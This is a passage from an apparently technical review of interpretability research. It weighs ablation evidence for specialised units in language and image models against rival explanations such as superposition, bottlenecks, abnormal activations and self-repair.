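The overlap figures are raw values, which Han and colleagues normalised only for a diagram. Two equally long lists with a Jaccard index of $J$ share a fraction $2J/(1+J)$ of their units. Two tasks from the same domain therefore share about 23% of their top units, and tasks from different domains share about 6%.

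Two random lists, each with 0.1% of a model's units, would share only 0.1% of their members, which is a Jaccard index of about 0.05%. The observed index between domains is 3.0%, about 60 times as high. Some of this excess must come from the top units being concentrated in certain layers. But even if all the lists came from the same tenth of the model, random lists would share 1% of their units, for an index of 0.5%, which is a sixth of the observed value. Tasks from different domains share far fewer units than tasks from the same domain, but many more than they would if the lists were independent.

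The shared units might do something that every task requires, such as turning a decision into an answer. The method would readily find such units because it estimates importance only at the last position in the prompt, just before the answer. It would miss units that contribute while the model reads the earlier words. The results may therefore understate how much of the model different domains share, particularly for reading the question.

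Even within a domain, most of the top units differ from task to task. Two language tasks share about 18% of their lists on average, so a unit on one list appears on an average of only about 1.3 of the other seven. That average could come from a common core, with 18% of each list appearing on all eight lists and the rest on only one, or from many small overlaps with no core. A domain module in the ordinary sense would need something like the core, and pairwise averages can't distinguish the two cases.

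Measurement error could also make tasks look more different than they are. Mishra found that importance rankings of single units barely agreed between two halves of the same data. If the lists for a single task varied as much, even the lists for two identical tasks would overlap only partly. Comparing lists made from two halves of each task's examples would show the most overlap one could expect between tasks.

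The separation also depends on the length of the lists. With the top 0.05% of units, overlap within domains was 5.4 times the overlap across domains. With the top 5%, it was 1.4 times as high (14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them). Longer lists overlap more by chance, but chance explains only part of this overlap, because the expected overlap index for random lists of 5% is 2.6%. In Qwen2.5-32B, ablating the top 5% of units for a task lowered accuracy by 43.0 points on tasks in the same domain and by 16.6 points on tasks in other domains. The units with the largest effects are therefore the most specialised, and the many units with smaller effects serve several domains.

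### Misleading and missing information

When Han and colleagues repeated the experiment in Qwen2.5-32B with zeros and average activations, the contrast between domains remained, but the damage was much smaller. Within formal reasoning, the loss fell from 32.9 points to 8.0 with averages and 6.2 with zeros. Within physical reasoning, it fell from 14.9 points to 1.8 with averages and 3.7 with zeros.

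The researchers explain that their main method actively pushes the model towards the wrong answer. Suppose that ten units each add 1 to the score of the right answer, which needs a total of 4 to win. Removing three of them lowers the score to 7, so the right answer still wins. If the same three units subtract 2 each instead, the score drops to 1 and the model gets the answer wrong. The main experiment therefore shows that the top units can determine the answer, while the smaller losses from removing them suggest that the model can usually answer correctly without them.

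Han and colleagues removed units but, unlike Gao and colleagues, didn't test whether the selected units are enough by themselves. Their results support specialisation and partial separation, but not self-sufficiency.

To show what such damage looks like in ordinary text, they also set the top 5% of units for one domain to zero in Qwen2.5-32B and asked it how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. Without the language units, the model made grammatical mistakes but reached the right physical conclusions. Without the physical reasoning units, its grammar was fine but its conclusions were wrong. This is a neat double dissociation, but it comes from a single question chosen to illustrate the result.

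### Whether the prompts explain the separation

Tasks in the same domain often use similar words. Physical tasks mention objects and materials, for instance, and social tasks mention people and feelings. Seven of the nine physical tasks also use the same prompt format, with two worked examples before the question. The overlap could therefore reflect similarities between the prompts rather than how the model solves the tasks.

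Han and colleagues addressed this by running the same analysis on GPT-2, a much older model with 124 million parameters. GPT-2 got both versions of a prompt right 77% of the time on the language tasks, but only 3% to 9% of the time on the reasoning tasks, compared with 25% for guessing. Overlap within domains was 2.7 times the overlap across them, but without the language tasks the ratio fell to 1.6 and was only borderline significant. The researchers conclude that separate reasoning domains appear only in models that can do the reasoning.

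The comparison makes it unlikely that the wording of the prompts alone produces all four groups. But GPT-2 usually preferred the same answer for both versions of a reasoning prompt, which left little difference in its output for the method to attribute to particular units, so the lists of units for these tasks may be mostly noise. A model with separate groups too weak to produce the right answer could also give the same result. Following one large model through training would be more informative, because it could show whether the separation appears before, after or together with the ability to solve the tasks.

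As a second control, the researchers measured the similarity of the prompts directly. They used a model trained to compare sentences to group the tasks by the meaning of their prompts. These groups had a score of 0.39 for agreement with the four domains, compared with 0.78 for groups based on overlapping units. Belonging to the same domain also predicted overlap after the researchers accounted for similarity, although the effect was weakest with this measure. Similar prompts therefore seem to explain part of the pattern but not all of it. Arithmetic in digits and arithmetic in words also share many units even though their prompts look very different, which supports this conclusion.

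### Other studies of language models

Evidence from other researchers is less clear-cut. Han and colleagues report that Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2026) found some separation between formal language tasks, which involve grammar and word meanings, and functional ones, which involve reasoning or retrieving knowledge. Han and colleagues object that the functional category combines abilities that depend on different networks in the human brain, so the comparison could miss separation between those abilities.

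AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) used a method from brain imaging to find units that respond selectively to language. Ablation confirmed that these units matter for language tasks, but the same approach gave mixed results for reasoning. The disagreement with Han and colleagues may come from how the units were chosen. AlKhamissi and colleagues chose units by how they respond, while Han and colleagues chose them by their estimated effect on the answer, which finds the important units more reliably in image classifiers. The two studies also used different tasks and models, so it is hard to tell whether the selection method explains the disagreement.

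Han and colleagues also say that most earlier studies looked at particular abilities and did not try to map the systems behind reasoning as a whole. They cite a 2026 paper by Yu and colleagues, *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models*, as an exception.

### Separation and the breadth of the distinction

The groups seem to be more separate when the distinction between them is broader, at least in language models. The best evidence comes from Han and colleagues, who compared tasks using the same models and methods throughout. They found that tasks in the same domain disrupt each other most, different kinds of reasoning do so much less, and language and reasoning hardly affect each other.

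The comparison within a domain is more relevant to the argument about categories, because recognising zebras and recognising horses are similar tasks, more like adding two numbers and adding three than like grammar and physics. By that analogy, similar classes should share many of the units that matter most. The 25.9-point loss on other tasks in the same domain supports modules for broad domains, but it is also evidence against separate modules for individual tasks.

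Results from image models fit this only in part. In the vision transformer that Pochinkov and colleagues studied, performance on related groups of animals fell together, and the networks that Dobs and colleagues trained had separate subnetworks for faces and objects. But Filan and colleagues found that training a network on both digits and lines, which are very different kinds of picture, did not make it more clustered than training it on lines alone. Csordás and colleagues, by contrast, found weights that served single classes as narrow as "cat".

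These studies are hard to compare because they measure different things. Weights can be separate even where units are shared, and a list with 12.5% of a network's units will look less specialised than one with 0.1%. Breadth is also confounded with differences in input and output. Two identical additions had separate weights because they used different input and output units, whereas an image classifier takes the same input for all its classes and gives one of them as the answer.

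A better test would measure how much the lists of most important units overlap for increasingly broad distinctions, such as two breeds of dog, dogs and cats, animals and vehicles, and objects and scenes. It would use one network, one way of choosing units and lists of equal length. Each overlap would need to be compared with the overlap in an untrained network and with the overlap between two lists for the same class. If separation depends on breadth, the overlap should fall at each step, and the step where it reaches chance would show how broad a category must be to have its own units.

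## Other explanations of concentrated importance

Removing a few units can sharply reduce accuracy on a class even in a network without modules. Those units may encode several features at once, or they may carry a signal used for every class. Removing them may also disturb later layers, and accuracy on other classes may remain high because other units carry the same information.

### Features that share units

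In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has units. Suppose two units represent three features. The first row of the table shows the two units' activations when each feature is present alone. Drawn as arrows, the features point 120 degrees apart.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both units intact | (1, 0) | (−0.5, 0.87) | (−0.5, −0.87) |
| Unit 1 removed | (0, 0) | (0, 0.87) | (0, −0.87) |
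| Unit 2 removed | (1, 0) | (−0.5, 0) | (−0.5, 0) |

Removing unit 1 erases feature 1. It also removes a quarter of the squared length of each of the other two features, but a later layer can still tell them apart. Removing unit 2 leaves feature 1 intact but makes the other two identical.

If each feature stands for a class, this is a double dissociation. Damaging unit 1 destroys recognition of class 1 and spares the other classes, while damaging unit 2 does the reverse. Unit 1 also passes a keep-only test, since it separates class 1 from the rest on its own. The network uses unit 1 for all three classes, even though these results make it look like a module for class 1.

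The class scores show that the classes share units. Suppose the next layer scores each class by multiplying the two activations by that class's own pair of numbers and adding the products. With both units intact, a picture of class 2 scores 1 for class 2 and −0.5 for each of the others, a lead of 1.5. Without unit 1, the lead falls to 0.75. The network still picks class 2, so accuracy doesn't change, but removing a module for class 1 would have left the lead at 1.5. The classes also interfere with each other when features 1 and 2 are present together. The activations then add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the score for class 1 falls from 1 to 0.5, which would not happen if the classes had separate modules.

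Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that training can produce such codes. They trained tiny networks to represent artificial features using fewer units than features, and then to recover the features. When the features were often present, a network with two units kept only the two most important ones. When the features were rare, it stored more of them, and interference was limited because two features seldom appeared together. The triangle in the table is one of the arrangements that emerged. These toy models show that superposition can happen, but not how common it is in real classifiers.

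The forum post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* also points out that superposition is only one possible reason why a unit responds to unrelated things. In the earlier example, one task depends on the sum of two activations and the other on their difference, so both tasks use both units even though there are no more features than units.

Klindt and colleagues found combinations of units that were more interpretable than single units, which is indirect evidence for superposition. In a layer of 256 units, the combinations were about equally interpretable whether the researchers looked for 128, 256 or 512 of them. This is consistent with the layer representing more features than it has units, although the method could also have split one feature into several similar combinations.

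### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the sharing. It turns a layer's activations $x$ into a longer list of features $f$, then rebuilds the activations from the list:

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)+c\bigr),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,f+b$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training adjusts the weights $W$ and the constants $b$ and $c$ so that $\hat x$ stays close to $x$ while most entries of $f$ are zero.

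An autoencoder with one entry for each of the three directions in the example would separate the features perfectly. When feature 2 is present, the ReLU changes the entry for feature 1 from −0.5 to 0. Deleting the entry for feature 1 and rebuilding the activations erases that feature and leaves the other two intact, which removing unit 1 can't do. So if superposition is widespread and the autoencoder works well, ablating its features should do more specific damage than ablating units.

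In vision models, many of these features correspond to classes. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) trained four kinds of autoencoder, with 200 features each, on DINOv2's activations for ten ImageNet classes. With one kind, tench, English springer, French horn and gas pump each had a single feature that identified the class perfectly. With the other three, many features tended to be active together. The choice of autoencoder therefore affects how modular a layer looks.

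*Steering Sparse Autoencoder Latents to Control Dynamic Head Pruning in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that unrelated classes used almost entirely different features, while the overlap was about 0.38 for "bowl" and "plate" and about 0.39 for "beaver" and "squirrel". Similar classes thus share autoencoder features, much as they share units. But both studies describe when features are active, which doesn't show that recognition depends on them.

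*Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) reports ablations in a transformer trained on recordings of brain activity. Removing the features tuned to one orientation of a striped pattern made the model much worse at identifying that orientation but hardly affected how well it identified the others. According to the paper, the model's original components mix several features and don't allow such precise interventions. This is what superposition predicts, but the task is very different from recognising objects.

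A more direct comparison is possible in language models, and it gave a different result. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of units or autoencoder features that would let Llama 3.1 8B choose between verb forms such as "is" and "are". About 200 units were enough. With everything else fixed at its average, the model preferred the right form nearly as strongly as the full model did, and removing only those units almost eliminated the preference. The same task took at least as many autoencoder features.

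Earlier comparisons favoured autoencoders partly because they used the output of each MLP block, where the weights have already mixed the units' activations. Using the activations themselves made the sets about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues suggest that features line up with units because the network applies its non-linear function to each unit separately. The result also depended on how they estimated importance. With integrated gradients, units still did somewhat worse than autoencoder features, and the gap closed only with a newer method called relevance patching.

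A small set of units isn't necessarily specific to one task. Li and Subramani (2026) tested this in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* with six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and school science questions. For each task, they collected the units that ranked among the most important 10% in at least half of the examples, then set them to zero. In Gemma-2-2B, zeroing a task's own units reduced accuracy more than zeroing another task's units, by an average of 29.7% of the original accuracy. For autoencoder features, the difference was 28.3%.

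In these language models, importance is about as concentrated in units as in autoencoder features, and units are just as specific. This counts against the idea that superposition makes single units useless for such studies. It doesn't rule out superposition, because autoencoders reconstruct activations imperfectly and can split one feature into several or merge different ones. A flawed autoencoder could fail to improve on units even if several features shared each unit. For image classes, a like-for-like comparison would rank units and autoencoder features by the same ablation and measure the damage to every class.

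### Units that every class needs

A bottleneck is a small set of units that carries or scales the signal for many classes at once, like the imaginary brightness unit or the 30 filters whose removal reduced Inception-v3 to chance accuracy. Removing a whole bottleneck ruins performance on every class, which is easy to notice, but the damage from removing part of one is harder to recognise because it can look specific to certain classes.

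Suppose that each class score is a constant plus the evidence for that class, and that one unit scales the evidence for every class. On a zebra picture, "zebra" has 6 points of evidence and a constant of 0, while "horse" has 4 points and a constant of 1.5, so "zebra" wins by 6 to 5.5. On a bus picture, "bus" beats "truck" by 10 to 2, with both constants at 0. If ablating this unit halves all the evidence, "horse" beats "zebra" by 3.5 to 3, while "bus" still beats "truck" by 5 to 1. The network now misclassifies the zebra picture but not the bus picture, even though the unit isn't specific to zebras.

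Two measurements would reveal the bottleneck. The lead of "bus" over "truck" has fallen from 8 to 4, but it would have stayed at 8 if the network had lost a module for zebras. Doubling the remaining evidence would also make the network recognize zebras again, which wouldn't happen if the evidence for zebras were gone.

Li and Subramani found clear signs of bottlenecks when they removed larger components (attention heads and whole MLP blocks). Removing a task's components usually did more damage than removing a random set of the same size and type, so testing only that task would have made them look specific to it. But removing another task's components did nearly as much damage. The average difference between removing a task's own components and another task's was only 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points, depending on how they estimated importance, compared with 29.4 and 26.8 points for single units.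 In Llama-3.2-3B, the lists for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLP blocks.

A July 2026 study of high-weight neurons by Chen and colleagues may be an example in image classifiers. They use "neuron" to mean a single weight, so removing one cuts one connection but leaves the unit running. They sorted the weights of LeNet, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 by size, divided them into ten equal bands, set one band to zero, and retrained the other weights for 20 epochs while holding that band at zero. Networks that lost the largest 10% of weights did not recover, but those that lost any other band mostly did. When the researchers divided the top 10% more finely, they found that the lasting damage in the two ResNets came from a narrow band around the largest 0.1%, and that retraining could make up for the loss of other large weights.

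This is evidence that a very small fraction of the weights contains something indispensable, and that the damage from losing it isn't just temporary. It doesn't show what that something is. Chen and colleagues measured only overall accuracy, so the band could serve all classes equally or contain separate weights for each. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so 0.1% is still roughly 11,000, and these could belong to a few units or to thousands.

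Chen and colleagues list further limits. Removing the largest weights also removes much of the network's capacity, which might explain why it fails to recover. The measured effects of single weights are close to noise in the larger networks, and the study includes no variance estimates or significance tests. The size of the lasting loss is also unclear, because the abstract gives 10% to 20% while the results section describes ResNets falling to chance on CIFAR-10. The experiment makes a bottleneck plausible, but repeating it and recording accuracy for each class would test the idea much better.

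### Damage from the removal itself

Ablation can also reduce accuracy on a class by giving later layers activations unlike those that occurred in training. If this disturbs every class equally, the classes closest to a decision boundary fail first, because a small change in their scores is enough to change the network's answer.

Suppose that removing a unit adds random errors with a standard deviation of 1 to the correct class's lead over the others. The network then misclassifies about 31% of the pictures in a class where every picture has a lead of 0.5, but about 0.1% in a class where every picture has a lead of 3. The first class seems to depend on the removed unit, but any other disturbance of the same size would have hurt it just as much.

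Classes differ in how much damage they withstand. *SALVE* (2025) progressively suppressed the autoencoder feature most strongly tied to a class and tracked accuracy on each class. Some classes were more robust than others, even with autoencoders trained from different starting points. *SALVE* attributes the differences mainly to the underlying network and partly to the features each autoencoder learned. Unequal distances from the decision boundary could be one cause.

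Disabling a unit can also push the model towards one answer. Suppose a unit has an activation of 6 on true statements and 4 on false ones, and a later layer answers "true" when the activation is above 5 and "false" when it is below 5. Setting the unit to zero makes the model answer "false" every time, so accuracy falls to 0% on true statements and stays at 100% on false ones. The unit then looks like a detector for true statements, even though it matters equally for both answers. Setting it to its average of 5 would remove the information without favouring either answer.

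Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, propose a scale for such cases. They take two matching statements, one true and one false, and let $m$ be the midpoint of the unit's two activations and $\Delta$ its activation on the other statement minus that on the current one. Replacing the current activation with a value $v$ then gives a dose of

$$\lambda=\frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}.$$

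A dose of 1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the statements, and −1 gives the unit its value for the opposite statement. In the example, zero ablation is a dose of −5 on the true statement and 5 on the false one, both far outside the natural range from −1 to 1. Mean ablation is neutral on average, but it can also give a large dose when a pair's two activations are close together. Researchers who use these methods therefore don't choose the dose, and it varies from pair to pair.

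An experimenter can distinguish a boundary effect from a module by looking at the class's easiest pictures. A small disturbance should flip borderline pictures but not those the network classifies by a wide margin, while losing a module should harm both. The near-total collapse in accuracy on "ski resort" after 20 units were removed is therefore hard to explain as a boundary effect, since even the clearest ski resorts must have failed. A 10-point drop in the worst-hit of 365 classes is much easier to explain as one. Testing random disturbances of the same size would also help, because fragile classes should fail under those too.

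### Backups and counterweights

Some networks partly compensate for damage immediately, without retraining. Researchers call this self-repair, and it makes a list of important units incomplete. In the best-known case, which Ahmad and colleagues summarise, GPT-2 Small completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Certain attention heads copy the name "Mary" to the output. When researchers removed these heads, others contributed more, and heads that had been suppressing the name did so less. *The Hydra Effect* described similar compensation between whole layers of a larger model. Rushing and Nanda later traced part of self-repair to the rescaling of activations and part to a few units that normally work against the answer. They concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

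Ahmad and colleagues argue that most of the apparent repair after a unit is removed doesn't require reserve components that switch on. Suppose a unit adds 6 points to the right answer, and a later unit always subtracts half of what the first one adds, so that together they contribute 3 points. Removing the first unit also ends the subtraction, so the score falls by 3 instead of 6. The later unit works by the same rule as before, even though it looks as if the network has repaired half of the damage.

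To test this, the researchers changed the dose gradually in four language models that judged statements true or false. A backup that switches on should do nothing until the loss passes some threshold, while a counterweight should respond in proportion. The contributions of 68 of the 81 later components changed reliably and roughly linearly with the dose. Of those 68, 52 were counterweights and the other 16 passed the signal on. The researchers had picked the components because their weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsehood, so the proportions may not hold for the rest of the network. They also studied only one task in detail, with a smaller check on the GPT-2 task.

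In the same four models, one or two units accounted for 53% to 57% of the preference for the right verdict. This figure comes from giving the units their values for the opposite statement, which supplies misleading information. If the effect is proportional to the size of the change in the units' values, only removing the information would reduce the preference by about half as much, or 27%.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes removing ten heads that retrieve information, one by one, from Pythia-410M, a small language model. As they were removed, the heads that suppress copying became steadily weaker and had almost stopped by the tenth removal, while backup heads contributed more. Cutting only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to selected later heads did not make the backup heads contribute more, so at least some self-repair seems to depend on indirect routes through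 the network.

Backups are hard to find in an intact network because removing one changes nothing. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) solves this by removing the main components first and then measuring how much more each remaining component matters than it did before. In the earlier example of a class that needs C and either A or B, removing A first would reveal B, while removing an irrelevant unit would still have no effect. The method recovered the known backup heads in GPT-2 Small and also found missing components in eight other models.

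Image classifiers also contain spare units. This is why a network that Amjad and colleagues trained could still classify images after losing more units from one layer than it needed in that layer for full accuracy. The units whose removal harms performance can therefore be far fewer than the units that contribute to classification.

Redundancy can also make damage look more specific than it is. Suppose that a unit supports recognition of both zebras and horses, but only horse recognition has a backup. Removing the unit destroys recognition of zebras but not horses, so an experimenter would call it a zebra unit. The experimenter can test this by removing the possible backups first. Removing the unit will then impair horse recognition if the unit also supports it, but should not if the unit belongs to a module for zebras.

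Even for one task, the list of most important units can change from example to example. Li and Subramani found that the units that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up about 4% of the top units for a typical example. Many of the other 96% may have had effects so small that their ranking was almost random. Still, two methods of estimating importance produced lists for the same task that overlapped little (a Jaccard index of 0.16), so neither list is likely to be complete.

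### How far the usual controls answer these explanations

Defenders of concentrated, specific units can point to several controls, but each answers only some of the rival explanations.

| Control | Superposition | Bottleneck | Abnormal activations | Backups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove random mixtures of units | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Repeat with other replacement values | No | No | Mostly | No |
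| Remove a random set of the same size | No | No | Partly | No |
| Remove units important for other classes or tasks | No | Mostly | Mostly | No |
| Remove autoencoder features instead of units | Partly | No | No | No |

The random-rotation control of Zhou and colleagues shows that units matter more for single classes than random directions do. Rotation preserves the total squared activation, so removing a random mixture took away as much activity on average as removing a unit, and it is unlikely that just any disturbance of that size would have done the same damage. But removing a unit that is active on only a few classes takes away all its activity on pictures of those classes, while removing a mixture takes away a little on every picture, so the disturbances were not equally large for the most affected class. The control also can't rule out superposition in which some features are aligned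 with units. In the three-feature example, removing unit 1 erases feature 1 completely, but removing a random direction almost never erases any feature completely.

Getting the same results with different replacement values mainly addresses the concern that the replacement itself causes abnormal activations. Li and Subramani reached the same conclusions whether they replaced activations with averages or zeros, and the contrast Han and colleagues found between domains also held when the replacement value changed. However, a unit that serves several features, or one that has a backup, would also give consistent results with every replacement value.

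The best test of the bottleneck explanation is to compare classes or tasks in both directions. If removing the units for one task harms that task far more than removing the units for another task does, and the reverse also holds, a signal that both tasks need can't explain the difference. Nor can the fragility of one task, because a fragile task should suffer from the removal of either set. The 29.4-point difference that Li and Subramani found for single units is strong evidence of this kind, but it is an average, and removing the units selected for the "Mary and John" task did not affect accuracy on that task at all. Accuracy can also miss a mild bottleneck that lowers the scores of every class but causes errors only in the weakest, so the comparison should include the scores of classes that are still classified correctly.

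None of these controls tests for backup units, because they all remove one set of units at a time from an intact network. When a class collapses, any backups were evidently not enough to save it, so they don't undermine that finding. But a class that survives may have used the removed units and relied on backups once they were gone. Ruling this out requires a second round of ablation in a network that has already lost its backup units.
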